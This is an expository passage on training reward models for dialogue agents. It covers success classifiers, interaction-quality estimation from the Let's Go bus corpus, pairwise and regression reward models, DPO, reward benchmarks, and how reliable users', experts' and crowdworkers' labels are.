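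The classifier also depended on the restaurant system. A hotel system has other search criteria, so its belief state has a different length and the old weights no longer fit. In 2018, Su and colleagues addressed this with a shorter vector of 74 numbers, which replaces the probabilities for each search criterion with a single number measuring how uncertain the system is about it. It also merges actions such as "ask about food" and "ask about area" into "ask". The 617-number vector predicted success only slightly better. *Multi-domain dialogue success classifiers for policy training* (Vandyke, Su and colleagues, 2015) had already used reformulated features to train policies in domains the classifier had never seen. These policies performed only slightly worse than policies trained with a classifier built for the domain, and the approach also worked with paid users.

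### Rating the quality of a call

A success classifier scores a smooth call and an exasperating one equally if both succeed after the same number of turns. In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) instead predicted interaction quality, which is an expert's rating of a dialogue up to a given turn. They argue that users decide whether to keep using a system, so their view of a call matters more than the system's assessment. Much of what annoys callers, such as hearing the same question again, is unrelated to their goal, so a model could detect it in any domain without knowing the goal.

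The training data came from the LEGO corpus, which Schmitt, Ultes and Minker (2012) introduced in *A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus of the CMU Let's Go*. Let's Go was a telephone service that gave real callers bus times in Pittsburgh. Ultes and colleagues used 200 dialogues with a total of 4,885 turns. Three experts had rated every turn from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied), and the median became the label.

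The ratings depend on the history of the call. For example, the annotation rules of the *LEGO Spoken Dialogue Corpus* tell raters to consider raising the score more slowly if a dialogue improves after going poorly for a long time. The 16 features therefore cover three time spans:

| Span | Features |
|---|---|
| Current turn | Whether speech recognition worked; its confidence; whether the system repeated its question; whether it made a statement or asked a question; whether it asked for confirmation |
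| Last three turns | Average confidence; numbers of successful recognitions, rejections, repeated questions and system questions |
| Whole dialogue so far | Average confidence; number of turns; number and share of successful recognitions; number and share of rejections |

None of the features describes buses or what the caller wants. The classifier is a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. When there are more than two classes, it combines several such boundaries. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) introduced this approach to interaction quality, using 52 features, in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*.

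### Is the classifier accurate enough?

Ultes and colleagues measured accuracy by unweighted average recall. The recall for a rating is the share of turns with that rating that the model classifies correctly, and the measure is the average over the five ratings:

UAR = (recall₁ + recall₂ + recall₃ + recall₄ + recall₅) / 5

A model that always predicts the most common rating can have high ordinary accuracy, but its average recall across the five ratings is only 0.2, because its recall is 1 for that rating and 0 for the other four. The support vector machine scored 0.55 on this measure, compared with 0.69 for humans on the same task.

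A model that is so often wrong may still be good enough for a reward, because most of its mistakes are small. Its accuracy is 0.89 if predictions one step away from the label also count as correct. In the reward that Ultes and colleagues use, one step on the scale is worth 5 points, while a success classifier that makes a mistake is off by 20. However, the 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered 3 would be within one step on every turn rated 2, 3 or 4.

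The figures are also too high because Ultes and colleagues tested the model by tenfold cross-validation on individual turns, so turns from the same call could be in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring turns share much of their history, and a model can do well by recognising calls it has already seen. Ultes (2019), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy*, repeated the test with whole dialogues held out. The support vector machine's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.44, and its accuracy within one step fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

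### From a rating to a reward

If iq is the predicted rating at the end of a call and T is the number of turns, the reward for the call is

reward = 5(iq − 1) − T

The rating adds between 0 and 20 points to the reward, the same range as the success term in the hand-written formula. In one call from the experiments, Ultes and colleagues' restaurant system repeated its greeting after the caller had already made a request, then asked about the price range three times in a row. It found a restaurant in seven turns, and the model rated the call 1. In another call, the system twice checked that it had understood the type of food and found a restaurant in six turns. The model rated it 4.

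| | Turns | Predicted rating | 20 × success − T | 5(iq − 1) − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | 7 | 1 | 13 | −7 |
| Confirmations | 6 | 4 | 14 | 9 |

Both calls succeeded, so the hand-written reward differs by one point, while the quality reward differs by 16.

*On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker, 2017) had tried a cruder version that gave 20 points for a rating of 4 or 5 and nothing otherwise. With a simulated caller in the bus domain, 56.3% of dialogues succeeded, compared with 45.4% when the reward was based on actual success, but the difference was not significant. The graded formula also distinguishes a terrible call from a mediocre one, which helps early in training, when few calls go well.

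### What happened in new domains

Ultes and colleagues then used the model trained on bus calls to reward agents for restaurants, hotels and other searches. They trained each policy on 1,000 simulated dialogues and tested it on 100, and averaged the results over three runs. For comparison, they trained other policies with the simulator's own record of success. Some of the results were:

| Domain | Speech errors | Success, success reward | Success, quality reward | Estimated quality, success reward | Estimated quality, quality reward |
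|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.88 | 3.96 |
| Cambridge restaurants | 30% | 84% | 76% | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Cambridge hotels | 0% | 97% | 96% | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Cambridge hotels | 15% | 79% | 66% | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 15% | 58% | 65% | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Laptops | 15% | 59% | 63% | 2.12 | 2.97 |

Estimated quality was higher with the quality reward in all 18 combinations of domain and error rate. This is unsurprising because the same model provided both the reward and the final estimate. Success was mostly similar, and its gains for San Francisco restaurants and laptops were not significant, but it fell significantly in four combinations. The worst case was Cambridge hotels with 15% speech errors, where success fell by 13 points while estimated quality rose by half a point.

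Ultes and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some domains differ more from the bus service, and noise makes the ratings less informative about success. A successful call full of misunderstandings is not much more satisfying than a failed one. Suppose the model would rate a noisy success 3 and a noisy failure 2. The quality reward then gives only 5 points for succeeding, so an agent that needs six more turns to find the right hotel does better to give up. The hand-written reward would give it 20 points for succeeding after the same six turns. The hotel results fit this explanation, since the agents trained on the quality reward had fewer successes and shorter calls (6.5 turns on average, against 7.3).

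The trial with people used Cambridge restaurants, the domain with the fewest search criteria. Ultes and colleagues recruited callers on Mechanical Turk and trained two policies with each of three rewards: task success, predicted quality, and the callers' own satisfaction ratings on a six-point scale. As in the study by Su and colleagues, the task-success policies learned only from calls where the caller's report matched the objective result. All three rewards led to similar success rates. Callers seemed slightly more satisfied when the reward was predicted quality than when it was task success, and slightly more satisfied again when it was their own ratings. The system also repeated itself less when trained on predicted quality, perhaps because repeated questions are among the quality model's features.

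These results show that a usable restaurant agent can be trained with a model fitted to bus calls. They are weak evidence that callers prefer that agent, because they come from learning curves for two policies per reward. The trial also did not include the domains where success in simulation had fallen most.

Ultes and colleagues point out that quality labels take more work to produce than success labels, but that 200 dialogues were enough, while a recurrent success classifier typically needs 1,000. The quality labels still required more individual judgements, because three experts each rated 4,885 turns, for a total of 14,655 judgements, compared with 1,000 for a set of success labels. However, the quality model can be reused in a new domain without new labels.

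### Combining success and quality

If a quality reward can make an agent neglect the task, an obvious remedy is to reward both. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, used the formula

reward = w × 20 × success + (1 − w) × 5(iq − 1) − T

where w is the weight on success. They trained restaurant agents under deliberately difficult conditions, with 15% speech errors and a simulated user who volunteered less information. They also tested a "gated" version, which gives points for quality only if the call succeeds.

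| Weight on success | Success | Estimated quality | Success, gated | Estimated quality, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 2.58 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 2.50 | 85% | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.34 | 88% | 2.54 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.96 | 87% | 2.31 |

Ultes and Maier chose a weight of 0.6 as a good compromise. Compared with a reward based on success alone, the ungated version lowers success by two points and raises estimated quality by 0.38. The gated version does at least as well on both measures at that weight.

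Ultes and Maier recorded what the agents did in 252 made-up dialogue states. Agents with more weight on quality asked for confirmation more often, including in many states where agents with more weight on success asked for new information. Ultes and Maier conclude that checking what the user said increases satisfaction. This may be true, but one of the model's 16 features is whether the system has just asked for confirmation, so the agents might have learned to do something that was common in good bus calls without making restaurant callers any happier. Nobody rated these dialogues, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

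The blended reward also depends on whether each call succeeded. The simulator provides this information, but real users' goals are hidden, so a classifier like that of Su and colleagues would have to estimate success.

### Neural estimators of interaction quality

Researchers must decide how much dialogue history the support vector machine uses, for instance by averaging over the last three turns. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues (2015) extended the LEGO corpus in *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus* and found that support vector machines performed similarly on the old, new and combined data. More data did not improve accuracy much, which suggests that the features or the type of model limited it.

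Rach, Minker and Ultes (2017), in *Interaction Quality Estimation Using Long Short-Term Memories*, used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to learn the relevant dialogue history. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network whose internal memory can preserve information over many turns. Their LSTM received only features of the current turn and performed as well as a support vector machine that used 25 hand-made summaries of earlier turns.

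Rach and colleagues also tested how long a bad turn affects the estimates. They replaced the second turn of each dialogue with a random turn from a point where the rating was 1, and measured how much the later predictions changed. The effect dropped clearly between the ninth and twelfth turns. Earlier work had found that the best hand-made summaries covered nine turns, so the network apparently learned a similar span from the data.

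Ultes's 2019 estimator is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the dialogue so far both forwards and backwards. It also has an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight each turn should have in the final estimate. It shows how misleading the usual test had been:

| Estimator | UAR, turns mixed | UAR, whole dialogues held out | Within one step, whole dialogues held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
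| LSTM of Rach and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

On mixed turns, the new network scored above the human figure of 0.69 because it could memorise a dialogue in training and then be tested on the same dialogue with one more turn. On unseen dialogues, it was still clearly the best of the three.

The bidirectional LSTM's better estimates changed the agents' performance only a little. Ultes trained and evaluated policies on simulated dialogues in five domains, using rewards based on the simulator's success label, the support vector machine or the LSTM. Average success was 98% for all three without speech errors. With 15% errors it was 92%, 89% and 91%, and with 30% errors it was 83%, 81% and 82%. For Cambridge hotels at 15% errors, the LSTM reward led to 93% success, compared with 89% for the support vector machine and 96% for the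 success label. For San Francisco restaurants it did worse than both, at 84%. Its most consistent benefit in noisy conditions was shorter dialogues, which averaged 7.7 turns at 30% errors, compared with 8.2 for each of the other rewards.

A model that is more accurate on recorded calls can also be a less reliable reward. Ultes and Maier returned to the support vector machine for their blended reward, despite its lower test score, because their simulated user volunteered less information than usual. The bidirectional LSTM got drastically worse when users behaved very differently from those in the training data.

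Each interaction quality rating covers the whole call so far, so the last rating can serve as a judgement of the entire dialogue. Ratings of single responses need to be combined instead. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, criticise earlier models that averaged them, because a user can be dissatisfied with a dialogue in which most turns succeeded. They trained a bidirectional LSTM jointly on ratings of turns and of whole dialogues.

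### Replacing the features with words

All the LEGO estimators described so far use measurements from the speech recogniser, and these can change even when the conversation doesn't. *IQ-Net* (Ling and Yao, 2020) explains that confidence scores may shift considerably when the recogniser is updated, which makes them unreliable in a large system such as Amazon's Alexa. Text chatbots have no such scores.

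*Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) predicts interaction quality from the words alone, using 400 LEGO dialogues. The best model was a recurrent network that summarises the words of each turn and then processes the sequence of turns. When whole dialogues were held out for testing, its recall was 0.55, about the same as Ultes's 0.54. Larger pretrained language models did worse (0.35 to 0.47), partly because the longest dialogues had thousands of words and did not fit into the available memory.

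The word-based model worked very well as a quality reward in its own domain. In a version of the bus task with six search criteria, agents trained on it succeeded in 97% of simulated dialogues, compared with 81% for agents trained on actual success. They also needed fewer turns, 8.9 instead of 11. The quality reward may have led to more successes because an untrained agent rarely completes a task with six criteria, and the success reward gives it almost no information about which failures came close. In an easier version with four criteria, both rewards led to 99% success.

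When Rojas-Barahona used the same model to train a restaurant agent, only 44% of dialogues succeeded, compared with 99% for the success reward. Results varied widely between runs (± 26 points), but the drop is far larger than any Ultes and colleagues saw with their 16 features. A repeated question is a bad sign in any domain, but a network trained on the words of bus callers learns little that applies to conversations about food.

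Some text-based models transfer better. Sun and colleagues collected satisfaction labels for several kinds of dialogue and found that text-based models predicted satisfaction better than feature-based ones. A recurrent network was the most accurate within a domain, but a model based on the pretrained language model BERT generalised better to new domains.

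## How are reward models that read the text itself fitted?

BERT had learned from a large amount of unlabelled text before anyone trained it to predict satisfaction. The reward models behind today's assistants start from much larger language models, which can already hold a conversation. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model with 70 billion weights.

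Such a model reads a prompt, which is the conversation so far, followed by one possible reply. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token. These numbers also depend on all the earlier tokens, so the list for the last token, h, can summarise the whole text. Developers add one layer that turns h into a reward:

r = w · h + b

The reward is still a weighted sum, like Walker's for the email agent, but h has thousands of entries, and training changes both the weights w and how the network computes h. People don't need to choose or annotate features, but they still have to judge which replies are good.

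### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual label is a preference comparison, for which an annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to rewards. It gives the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. If a's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

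Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss for each pair is then

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model's reward for reply a is 1 higher than its reward for reply b. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator also chose a, and 1.31 if the annotator chose b. The size of the correction depends on the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. This is the success classifier's cross-entropy loss, with the difference between the two replies' rewards as its input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning,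 describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences.

Because the loss contains only differences between rewards, comparisons cannot determine the rewards themselves. Adding 100 to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change the loss, since (r(a) + 100) − (r(b) + 100) = r(a) − r(b), and the added number can be different for each prompt. Two replies with rewards of 4 and 3 may therefore both be excellent or both be useless.

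The model also assumes that a single score per reply explains everyone's choices. A difference of 1 between two replies' scores could mean that every annotator is a little unsure, or that 73% of them firmly prefer one reply and the rest firmly prefer the other.

### Fitting a reward to ratings

Regression on ratings avoids the problem of the missing zero point. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators rated each reply on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model with five outputs learns to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error. A helpfulness score of 4 stands for a perfectly helpful reply and 0 for an unhelpful one, so developers can use the model to remove all training examples below a certain quality. By contrast, the best pairwise model of Wang and colleagues gave rewards from −33.5 to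 2.7 on one benchmark, and no point on that range marks where replies become acceptable.

The five ratings still have to be combined into a single reward, so someone must decide how much correctness counts relative to coherence, and whether verbosity is good or bad. This is the weighting problem that PARADISE was designed to solve. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the helpfulness ratings alone, which leaves the weighting to the annotators.

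### Which works better on the same data?

Earlier comparisons of the two methods had used different data for each. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate both replies to a prompt and then to say which was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people labelled each pair. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

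Researchers have tried three versions of the pairwise loss, which differ in how they use m, the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). The plain version leaves m out. The margin version uses σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the gap between the two rewards to at least about m. The scaled version multiplies the plain loss by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data.

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two replies higher. Its "Chat-Hard" category is meant to test whether the model can tell great replies from good ones.

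| Training method | RewardBench, overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Pairwise, plain | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Pairwise, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Pairwise, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled pairwise | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best regression model and the best pairwise model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart, which is too small a difference to show that either is better. Combining the methods improved the score, and extrapolating the weights beyond the end of training raised it to 94.1. The two kinds of label probably contain different information. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

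RewardBench tests only whether a model scores the better reply higher, so it doesn't measure one advantage of regression, which is that its scores are meaningful on their own. The ranking of methods may also depend on the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared pairwise models with classifiers that judge each reply separately, and the classifiers generally did better on two datasets. Those experiments used an existing reward model instead of human judges.

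### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also train an agent on preference comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy itself until it makes the chosen replies relatively more likely. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, describe the usual procedure. They first train a language model to imitate the chosen replies and keep a frozen copy of the result. Then they continue training on the pairs with the loss

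loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))])

Here a is the chosen reply and b is the rejected one. The policy writes a with probability π(a), and the frozen copy writes it with probability π₀(a). The constant β controls how far the policy may move from the copy.

This is the pairwise loss with β × log(π / π₀) in place of the reward. The substitution works because, if π maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀, that reward equals β × log(π / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is the same for both replies, so it cancels.

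Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b. The difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring a. To reach 73%, the ratio of the two replies' probabilities would have to shift by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes in the probability of each token can produce a shift that large, because they multiply across a reply that can be hundreds of tokens long.

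DPO is simpler, but it learns only from the replies in the dataset, while a reward model can also score new replies that the agent writes during training. Wang and colleagues tried both with their labels, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges replies to 500 difficult prompts, the original model scored 55.7 and the best DPO version 52.9. With the reward model, two reinforcement learning algorithms scored higher: PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE 85.0. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than whether a reward model is used. REINFORCE also made replies longer, but it still scored higher on a second test that corrects for length, with 57.6 against 41.1 for the best DPO version.

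### How large are the datasets?

The largest datasets now contain thousands of times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, but people did not label most of those comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had more than 6,400 annotators compare replies to 40,476 prompts, again with three to five people per item. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Its developers added pairs in which a weaker language model wrote the good reply and a stronger one wrote the bad reply, for instance by answering a slightly different question. They explain that the good and bad replies would otherwise be too easy to tell apart.

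*WorldPM* (2025) took 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Annotators checked a small part of the data by hand, and language models used those examples as a guide to check more. (Whether AI judges can replace people is a question for a later section.)

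In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. However, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion weights to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. This is encouraging for anyone with a limited budget, although 290,000 labels is still far more than the success classifiers needed.

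### How accurate are they on current benchmarks?

The original RewardBench is no longer much use for comparing the best models, because several score above 95%. According to Wang and colleagues, the right answers to its maths problems are also formatted differently from the wrong ones, which gives reward models an accidental clue. They also say that GPT-4 decided some of the "correct" preferences, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

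Three newer benchmarks are harder. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) explains that, outside one special subset, each case has one good reply and three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. RM-Bench takes good replies from one strong model and inserts errors, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models that output a single number.

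| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (HelpSteer2, 2024) | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| HelpSteer3, English data (2025) | – | – | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data (2025) | – | – | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

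In June 2026, the Skywork model still had the highest scores in *Skill-RM*'s (2026) comparison among reward models that output a single number. On RewardBench 2, it is right in 98% of cases about whether a reply stays on topic, but in only 66% about whether a reply follows precise instructions.

Reward models also tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted replies. RM-Bench tests this by making the wrong reply longer or adding headings and lists to it. The INF-ORM model picks the right reply in 92% of cases when that reply is the longer or more formatted one, and in 54% when the wrong reply is. For the Skywork model, the figures are 97% and 87%.

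Generative reward models write a critique before they give a score. Wang and colleagues trained some on HelpSteer3 and reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, slightly more than their best pairwise models. The generative models started from a different base model, so the critiques may not be the only reason for the higher scores. Each judgement also took over a hundred times as much computation as with the pairwise models, which the researchers considered impractical for training agents. Some developers have since used generative reward models in training anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an assistant with one that its developers calibrate against human labels.

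### Does a more accurate reward model train a better agent?

Wang and colleagues used three of the models in the table to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard before this training. The multilingual HelpSteer3 model had the highest RM-Bench score of the three but raised the Arena Hard score the least, to 69.8. The English model raised it to 87.0, and the older HelpSteer2 model raised it to 80.7.

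One possible explanation is style. When the wrong reply was the longer one, the English model's accuracy dropped from 85% to 60%, while the multilingual model's dropped only from 85% to 78%. A reward model that gives longer replies higher scores should train an assistant to write more, and the language model that judges Arena Hard may also score longer replies higher. If so, the score of 87.0 partly reflects a bias that the two models share.

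*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for training an agent well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that in creative writing, generative reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than those that answered directly, but usually trained worse policies.

### Single replies and whole dialogues

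Most of these benchmarks test single replies, and most training data has the same limit. The prompts in HelpSteer3 average 3.5 turns, but annotators compared only the last reply. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is typical, because people take much longer to compare two long conversations than two replies.

Every turn in a dialogue has a different history, so it counts as a different prompt, and the rewards for all replies to a prompt can shift by the same constant without changing how well they fit the comparisons. This is a problem for an agent that maximises the return, and more data of the same kind cannot fix it. Suppose a restaurant agent finds a place in three turns with a reward of 2 for each reply, while a slower agent takes six turns with a reward of 1.5 each. The returns are 6 and 9, so the slower agent has the higher return. Subtracting 2 from every reward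 fits the annotators' choices equally well, but it changes the returns to 0 and −3, so the faster agent now has the higher return.

Comparing whole dialogues that begin the same way solves this, because a single reward then covers everything that follows. Li and colleagues created such pairs automatically by taking the beginning of an existing conversation and having a language model play both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. In one copy the assistant answered normally, while in the other it secretly answered a slightly different question at each turn, which made that copy worse throughout. They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with the usual pairwise loss.

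They then used the model to pick the best of several replies at each of three turns. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred the resulting conversations to those built with a model trained only on ordinary pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the training pairs, so the new model may have learned to favor the kind of replies Gemini prefers. No people rated the conversations.

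Tests of longer conversations mostly use general language models as judges, rather than pairwise reward models. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, explain that single-reply tests cannot reveal faults such as contradicting an earlier turn or forgetting an instruction. In each pair of conversations in their benchmark, one conversation has a flaw in exactly one turn. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) similarly compares complete interactions for agents that use tools.

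The available scores suggest that reward models become less accurate as conversations get longer. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even two-turn conversations were harder for reward models than single replies. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on conversations that could run to hundreds of turns. The models had to decide which of two running summaries had kept track of the conversation better. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 68%, where guessing gives 50%, but it scored 87% on a comparable task about writing long texts. Judging a summary differs from judging an agent's replies, and newer models may do better.

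Length alone causes some errors. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had four generative reward models compare pairs of answers to questions about documents. Most did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, and the best was right almost every time, but at 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50% accuracy. Some judgements were not based on the text or contradicted the models' explanations. Further training on long examples raised one small model's average score on the full benchmark from 31% to 44%, where guessing gives 37.5%.

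## What do human annotators label, and how reliable are their labels?

Training fits a reward model to its labels even if they are wrong. Three groups of people supply these labels: users who took part in the dialogue, experts who listen to or read it afterwards, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. These groups answer different questions and lack different information.

| Labeller | Typical question | What they label | What they cannot know |
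|---|---|---|---|
| User | Did you find all the information you were looking for? | Usually the whole dialogue | Whether the information was correct |
| Expert | How good has the call been so far, from 5 to 1? | Usually each turn, sometimes a reply or a whole dialogue | What the user wanted but never said |
| Crowdworker | Did the system provide what the user wanted? | A whole dialogue or a single reply | What the user wanted but never said and, from a transcript, how they sounded |

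### Users who forget and users who hang up

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues had 252 paid users make 2,960 calls to a Cambridge information line. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a TV, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. After each call, users pressed 1 if they believed they had completed the task and 0 if not. They reported success in 76.9% of calls, but the system had given all the required information in only 53.8%.

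Most of the errors were reports of success after incomplete calls. Users reported success after 94% of the completed calls, but also after 57% of the incomplete ones. The rate for incomplete calls was 26% with an agent that acted at random and 68% with one that had already learned from a user simulator. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failure is harder to spot when an agent behaves sensibly than when it behaves irrationally. If so, users' labels get less reliable as the agent improves.

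The agent received 20 points for each reported success, so it earned an average of 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 points for a completed task and 0.57 × 20 = 11.4 for an incomplete one. Completing the task therefore raised the average reward by 7.4 points instead of 20. The agent also lost one point per turn, so if it needed eight more turns to finish the task, it would have earned more by leaving the task unfinished.

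Some of these users had probably forgotten part of the task, like the caller who never asked for Cote's address. Su and colleagues add that paid users worry about their payment when they answer, and that real users may not want to be impolite.

Objective and subjective success disagreed in about 30% of the calls that Gašić and colleagues compared in 2011, and in a similar share of calls in Su and colleagues' 2016 experiment. They disagreed in about 40% of calls in the experiment that needed 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues found disagreement in only 15% of calls (193 of 1,274) in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), even though some of their tasks were harder, such as finding two restaurants.

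Filtering out calls whose two ratings disagree seems to be worth the loss of data. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues trained one policy on 1,952 recorded calls and another on only the 1,362 in which the ratings agreed. The policy trained on fewer calls did better with a simulated user.

Real users often hang up before anyone can ask them for a rating. Asking after every turn is even less practical, according to *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013). Callers would have to press a button or speak their rating each time, which would change the conversation, make the call longer and more expensive, and perhaps discourage them from calling again. Users' ratings of single turns therefore come mostly from laboratories.

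### How much of the agreement is chance?

The percentages from the 2011 calls imply roughly these numbers:

| | User reported success | User reported failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 1,497 | 95 | 1,592 |
| Task not completed | 780 | 588 | 1,368 |
| Total | 2,277 | 683 | 2,960 |

The two ratings agree on 1,497 + 588 = 2,085 calls, or 70.4%. But they would often agree even if they had nothing to do with each other, because "success" is the more common answer in both. Multiplying the shares for each answer gives the agreement to expect by chance:

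0.538 × 0.769 + 0.462 × 0.231 = 0.520

Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as the kappa in PARADISE:

κ = (0.704 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.38

The same calculation works for ratings from 1 to 5. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) uses it to compare two annotators, adding up the chance of a match on each of the five scores. This unweighted version treats a 4 against a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 5, whereas weighted kappa penalises near misses less.

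Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) compares only how two raters rank the items. If one rater always gives one point less than the other, ρ is 1 even though they never give the same score.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every item belongs in one category. Suppose two annotators each mark 98 of 100 replies as coherent, but choose different replies as incoherent. They agree on 96 replies, and kappa is slightly below zero because the agreement expected by chance is 96.1%. *CAUSE* (2024), a study of models that estimate satisfaction, therefore reports plain percentages for coherence (95% to 98% agreement) and kappa only for satisfaction.

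### Experts with a rulebook

Schmitt and colleagues had three advanced students of computer science and engineering rate the Pittsburgh bus calls as experts. Earlier attempts at rating dialogues turn by turn had produced correlations of only 0.04 to 0.32 between raters, so the researchers wrote 16 rules. Under these rules, raters should reflect the user's point of view as objectively as possible. Every call starts at 5, and the rating normally changes by at most one point per turn. It can drop by two if the caller suddenly gets frustrated, or straight to 1 if they hang up in frustration.

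Even with these rules, kappa was only 0.31, while ρ was 0.72. The students mostly agreed on which turns were worse, but not on how bad they were. One gave the lowest rating about 440 times, and the other two about 1,000 times each. All three gave different ratings on 21% of the turns. A majority vote could not settle those cases, so the final label is the median.

Some of the correlation between raters probably comes from the rating rules. If every call starts at 5 and ratings move slowly, two raters will produce similar curves for any call that gets worse.

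Ultes and colleagues compared experts' ratings with users' own, using data from a laboratory study in which 38 people made 128 calls to the bus system and rated every turn. Experts later rated the same 2,897 turns. Between the two sets of ratings, kappa was 0.5 and ρ was 0.66, which the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* takes as evidence that expert ratings are a valid substitute for user ratings. The users' ratings also started at 5 in every call, so this correlation may be somewhat inflated too.

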